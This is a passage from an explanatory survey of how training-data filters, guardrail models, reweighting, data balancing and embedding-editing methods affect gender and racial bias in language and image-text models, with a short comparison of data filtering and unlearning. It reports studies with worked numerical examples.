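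With so few models, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link remains possible. Abdullah X measured associations from the models' answers rather than their vectors, and the invented candidates came with clear evidence on four criteria, so a surname had little chance to affect the outcome. Abdullah X also cites earlier audits in which changing only the applicant's name did alter language models' hiring and salary recommendations.

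## Filters and corrections in large language and image models

Developers of large models already filter their training data on a large scale, mainly to remove pornography, abuse and low-quality text. These filters are rarely designed to remove stereotypes, but they also affect how often the data mention women and minorities, and in what contexts. Audits have found that blocklists and toxicity classifiers remove text about women more often than text about men, although this changes the overall balance only slightly. In models that link images with text, balancing the data and correcting the vectors both reduce some biases, but neither method reduces bias on every measure.

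### How filters choose web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Three of them score the text itself:

- A blocklist flags any sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context.
- A toxicity classifier, trained on labelled comments, estimates how likely a sentence is to be toxic. Developers remove sentences above a chosen threshold.
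- A quality classifier learns to distinguish trusted text, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. Developers remove pages that look too unlike the trusted text.

A blocklist that includes "sex" will remove health advice along with pornography. A toxicity classifier can make a similar mistake because of its training data. Suppose 100 of the labelled comments contain the word "lesbian" and 60 of those are abusive. A classifier that relies on the word alone would give a woman's harmless description of herself as a lesbian a 60 per cent chance of being toxic.

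In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large web corpus filtered with a blocklist. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), Dodge's team found that such blocklists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers. Also in 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that filtering out identity terms can make a model work less well for the people those terms describe.

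Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks on newer models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers no longer released their filtering code and that reports on ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Auditors therefore have to rebuild known filters and run them on a sample of the web.

### Whom the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people derived from Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

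| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist (mostly sexual words) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase blocklist (mostly slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
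| Quality classifier, trained on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, trained on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock blocklist removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it removed so little text that the balance hardly changed. Women made up 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering and, at these rates, about 21.2 per cent afterwards. The quality classifier trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, would raise their share to 24.7 per cent. The shortage of women therefore comes mostly from the web pages or from the database, which has far more entries for men.

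The effect is larger for some kinds of text. Among Western women, the occupation that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common occupations before filtering. Removing these mentions makes women slightly rarer in the data but may also weaken an association between women and sex, so whether the filter increases or reduces bias depends on which of these effects someone measures.

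Quality classifiers are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences and about 90 per cent of those that another filter had flagged as harmful. The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55 and 69 per cent, respectively. Both classifiers therefore kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The toxicity filters also disagreed with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

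The benchmark counts only named people with a database entry, so it misses most private individuals and every mention of a group. It also applies the toxicity filters to single sentences, so a developer who discards a whole page over one flagged sentence would lose more text.

### Guardrails and human judgement

Stranisci and colleagues extended the audit in June 2026 to words for groups, such as "woman", "transgender" and nationalities. They also added three guardrails, models that check users' prompts and a language model's answers. Guardrails don't change the training data, but they can suppress topics that the filters have already suppressed. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged. It omits a fourth filter, HateBERT, which flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences about any group.

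| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
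| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

These rates are so high because the table covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This restriction can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a blocklist flags 100 sentences about men and 100 about women, out of 10,000 each. If the other filters flag another 100 sentences about men but only 60 about women, the blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 50 per cent for men and 62.5 per cent for women. The earlier benchmark avoids this problem because its rates cover all mentions, and there too the Shutterstock list removes more text about women. No such check exists for transgender people or Central Americans.

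Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the three guardrails and the Shutterstock list, but offer little support for the other filters. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and the Dolma classifier flagged the two at almost the same rate. The 99.3 per cent rate for Central America is also odd, and suggests that many of the sentences came from similar pages, perhaps sexual advertisements, rather than from ordinary writing about the region.

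MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with the Shutterstock list. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.50 for both, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The gap between women and men may therefore come from sexual content in all of them, because such content mentions women more often.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that a guardrail had flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a medical description of how doctors examine warts. But the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages do not estimate the error rate on ordinary web text. The students' standard also varied. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers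 as commodities, and marked 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers invisible.

Neither audit trained a model on the filtered text, so neither shows how the filters affect what a model learns. Trhlik and colleagues trained small models without toxic sentences and found less bias. Zheng and colleagues found that removing stereotypes about one group could raise or lower other groups' scores.

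### Reversing the effect of a filter

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, and how filtering affected a trained model. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these pictures as possible, because it reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The classifiers removed about 5 per cent of the data, most of it harmless.

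To check the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent, which may explain the difference. OpenAI suggested that the data may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filter's classifiers may be biased.

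These reductions seem too small to explain the result for "a ceo". If women were in half the pictures before filtering, they would still be in 47.8 per cent afterwards. The filter may have removed an unusually large number of pictures of women in business, or the generator may exaggerate small majorities.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and gave each remaining image the weight

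$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

Suppose the data contain 100 cats and 100 dogs, and the filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered images but only a third of the filtered ones. A classifier that recognises only the species would give a dog a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, and hence a weight of 1.5. A cat would get a weight of 0.75. The 25 remaining dogs then have a total weight of 37.5, as do the 50 remaining cats, which restores the original balance.

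This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A classifier that could reproduce the filter exactly would score every image the filter kept as equally typical of the filtered data, so they would all get the same weight and nothing would change. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on vectors from a small image model, which can recognise broad categories but not the filter's exact boundary.

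After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1 per cent of their original values. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights and reported that its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model, but gave no figures. The weights were meant only to restore the balance of the original data, in which chief executives were already mostly men, whereas Kamiran and Calders chose weights that make group and attribute independent.

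### Balancing the data for an image-text model

CLIP is a model with two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A program can then search for pictures or sort them into categories by comparing their vectors with that of a written description. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-text pairs, to find out how much balancing the data helps.

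They distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share and a target share. Association bias is the difference in how common an attribute y is in the two groups:

$$\left| P(y \mid \text{woman}) - P(y \mid \text{man}) \right|$$

The 100 invented biographies from earlier sections describe 50 men and 50 women, so with a target of one half they have no representation bias. But 64 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women are engineers, so their association bias is 0.48. Likewise, a model has representation bias if its predictions favour "man" over "woman" on average across all kinds of pictures, and association bias if it matches "engineer" more strongly with pictures of men than with pictures of women.

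The balancing algorithm gave each gender its target share and made gender independent of occupation, which removed about 10 per cent of the examples. A second version also made gender independent of proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", to reduce indirect bias. For example, a model may link pilots to men even after balancing, because a cockpit looks like machinery and machinery appears with men in other pictures.

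Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. Training longer on the original data did not reduce representation bias, and it made association bias worse. Adding the proxies, the most obvious data-side remedy for indirect bias, reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger vectors and more training data. But it left more association bias, the direct link between gender and jobs, than balancing without them did. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the additional constraints competed with the original ones, since an algorithm cannot always satisfy them all at once.

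They also switched some models between original and balanced data during training. Representation bias depended heavily on which data came last, even when that data made up only a tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A little further training on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference for one gender, but it does much less to separate gender from occupation.

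Balancing the data tended to improve image classification but worsen searches that match images with captions. With better-quality data and a newer model design, SigLIP, the searches no longer got worse. The share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption among its top five rose from 86 to 87 per cent, and classification accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77 to 77.5 per cent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that balancing data is not enough to make the systems built on such models fair.

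### Editing the features of a finished image-text model

Most users of CLIP cannot retrain it, but they can correct its vectors. The simplest method finds a gender direction from phrases such as "a photo of a man" and projects it out of the vector for a search query. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* recommends projecting out a whole subspace because editing individual entries of a vector misses too much of the bias. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) does edit individual entries, but only after converting the vector into a form whose entries have more specific meanings.

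Their method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and can convert the list back. They trained it on 8.5 million captions, with 16,384 features. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", the method works as follows:

1. Convert the query's vector into features. Let h be the strength of one feature.
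2. Compute a content score $S_c$, the share of 328 neutral captions in which the feature is weaker than in the query.
3. Compute a bias score $S_b$, which is high if captions about one group, such as men, activate the feature more than both neutral captions and captions about other groups do.
4. Replace h with
$$h' = Mh + (1-M)m, \qquad M = (1 + S_c - S_b)^2$$
where m is the feature's median strength in the neutral captions.
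5. Convert the new features back into an ordinary CLIP vector.

Suppose "doctor" activates a male feature at 0.5, the feature's neutral level is 0.1, and its scores are $S_c = 0.5$ and $S_b = 0.9$. Then M is 0.36, and the activation falls to 0.24. If a medical feature has an activation of 0.4, a neutral level of 0, and scores of $S_c = 0.9$ and $S_b = 0.4$, then M is 2.25, and the activation rises to 0.9.

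The formula works poorly when a stereotype is strong. If "nurse" activates a female feature more strongly than 95 per cent of the neutral captions do, the content score is 0.95. Even with a bias score of 0.98, M is 0.94 and the feature hardly changes. The method treats whatever is distinctive about a query as part of its meaning, so for a given bias score it corrects the strongest associations least.

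The table compares ordinary projection with the version that uses only captions about the groups, on a smaller and a larger CLIP model. The first three rows measure how far the mix of people in the top 500 search results for queries such as "a photo of a criminal" departs from an even-handed one, with 0 being ideal. FairFace and CelebA are collections of face photographs. The CelebA search results come from the supplement to *SEM*.

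| Measure | Smaller: original | Smaller: projection | Smaller: SEM | Larger: original | Larger: projection | Larger: SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender imbalance, FairFace | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Gender imbalance, CelebA | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| Race imbalance, FairFace | 0.237 | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.244 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Recognising blond hair, accuracy for the worst group (%) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 82.4 |
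| Searches by hair colour, precision (%) | 62.9 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

Sparse Embedding Modulation was more consistent than projection and kept more useful information, but projection did better on gender imbalance in three of the four comparisons. On UTKFace, another collection of faces, Sparse Embedding Modulation slightly increased racial imbalance in both models. BendVLM, which also uses labelled photographs, reduced gender imbalance on FairFace to 0.009 and 0.005, far lower than the other two methods did.

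Guimard and colleagues also compared the vectors for phrases such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor". The average similarity was 0.956 originally, 0.916 after projection and 0.974 after the new method. The increase after the new method is weak evidence that gender is gone, because according to the supplement, a linear probe could identify gender in the original vectors with 100 per cent accuracy despite their high similarity. Unlike linear erasure, the new method does not guarantee that such a probe will fail.

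Correcting several biases at once can make a classifier less accurate. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested CLIP on pictures in which two misleading clues, the background and a nearby object, usually match the type of car. On the group of pictures where it did worst, an ordinary classifier on uncorrected vectors scored 38.7 per cent. After correction with PRISM, a method that learns a projection from biases suggested by a language model, worst-group accuracy was 3.2 per cent. Giving PRISM the two actual biases raised it only to 17.7 per cent.

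Mertia and colleagues point out that the two bias directions overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other. They also suggest that removing several directions deletes information about the cars. The second explanation fits the results better, because overall accuracy fell from 81.2 to 67.9 per cent even with the correct biases. The experiment did not involve social groups, but a developer who tries to remove gender and race together could have the same problem.

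### Filtering compared with unlearning

Researchers have also compared changing the data with correcting the finished model as ways to remove unwanted knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep knowledge of biology out of a model with 254 million parameters. In one approach, they removed the biology articles from the Wikipedia training data. In another, they trained on all the articles and then applied unlearning, which trains the finished model further to disrupt its internal vectors for the subject. They then trained each model on text that included biology and counted the steps until it predicted such text as well as an untreated model.

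The unlearned model took 50 steps. The filtered model took 325, or 350 if the filter had also removed related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Unlearning had apparently hidden much of the knowledge, while the filtered model had to learn it from the beginning.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same pattern for medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size but depended on the kind of filter. To recover this knowledge, a model whose filter had hidden individual medical words needed 13 times as much text as the largest unlearned model, while one whose filter had removed whole documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

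This resembles the argument that post-hoc debiasing only hides bias, but the result may not carry over to stereotypes. Neither study tested a projection method or a social bias. Biology is a topic with its own articles and vocabulary, and made up 3.7 per cent of the text, whereas a stereotype is spread across ordinary sentences, most of them harmless on their own. In the invented counts from the first section, "nurse" occurs 20 times near "his" and 80 times near "her". If ten of the sentences with "her" state a stereotype outright and a filter deletes them, the counts become 20 and 70, and the log of the ratio changes only from −1.39 to −1.25.

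The aim also differs, because a filter for biology succeeds if the model stays ignorant of the subject, but a developer who wants to remove a stereotype still needs the model to understand both "nurse" and "she". Rathi and Radford make a similar distinction for toxicity. A model trained without medical text can recognise the subject because its words are unfamiliar, whereas a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in other contexts. Earlier research they cite found that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

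During further training, a filtered model relearns biology only if the new data includes text about biology, but almost any ordinary text can teach a stereotype again. Some evidence suggests that balancing the data early has a lasting effect. The models that Webster and colleagues pretrained on gender-swapped text relearned gender associations more slowly than the original BERT. The results for CLIP are less encouraging, because its general tendency to favor one gender depended heavily on the data it was trained on last.
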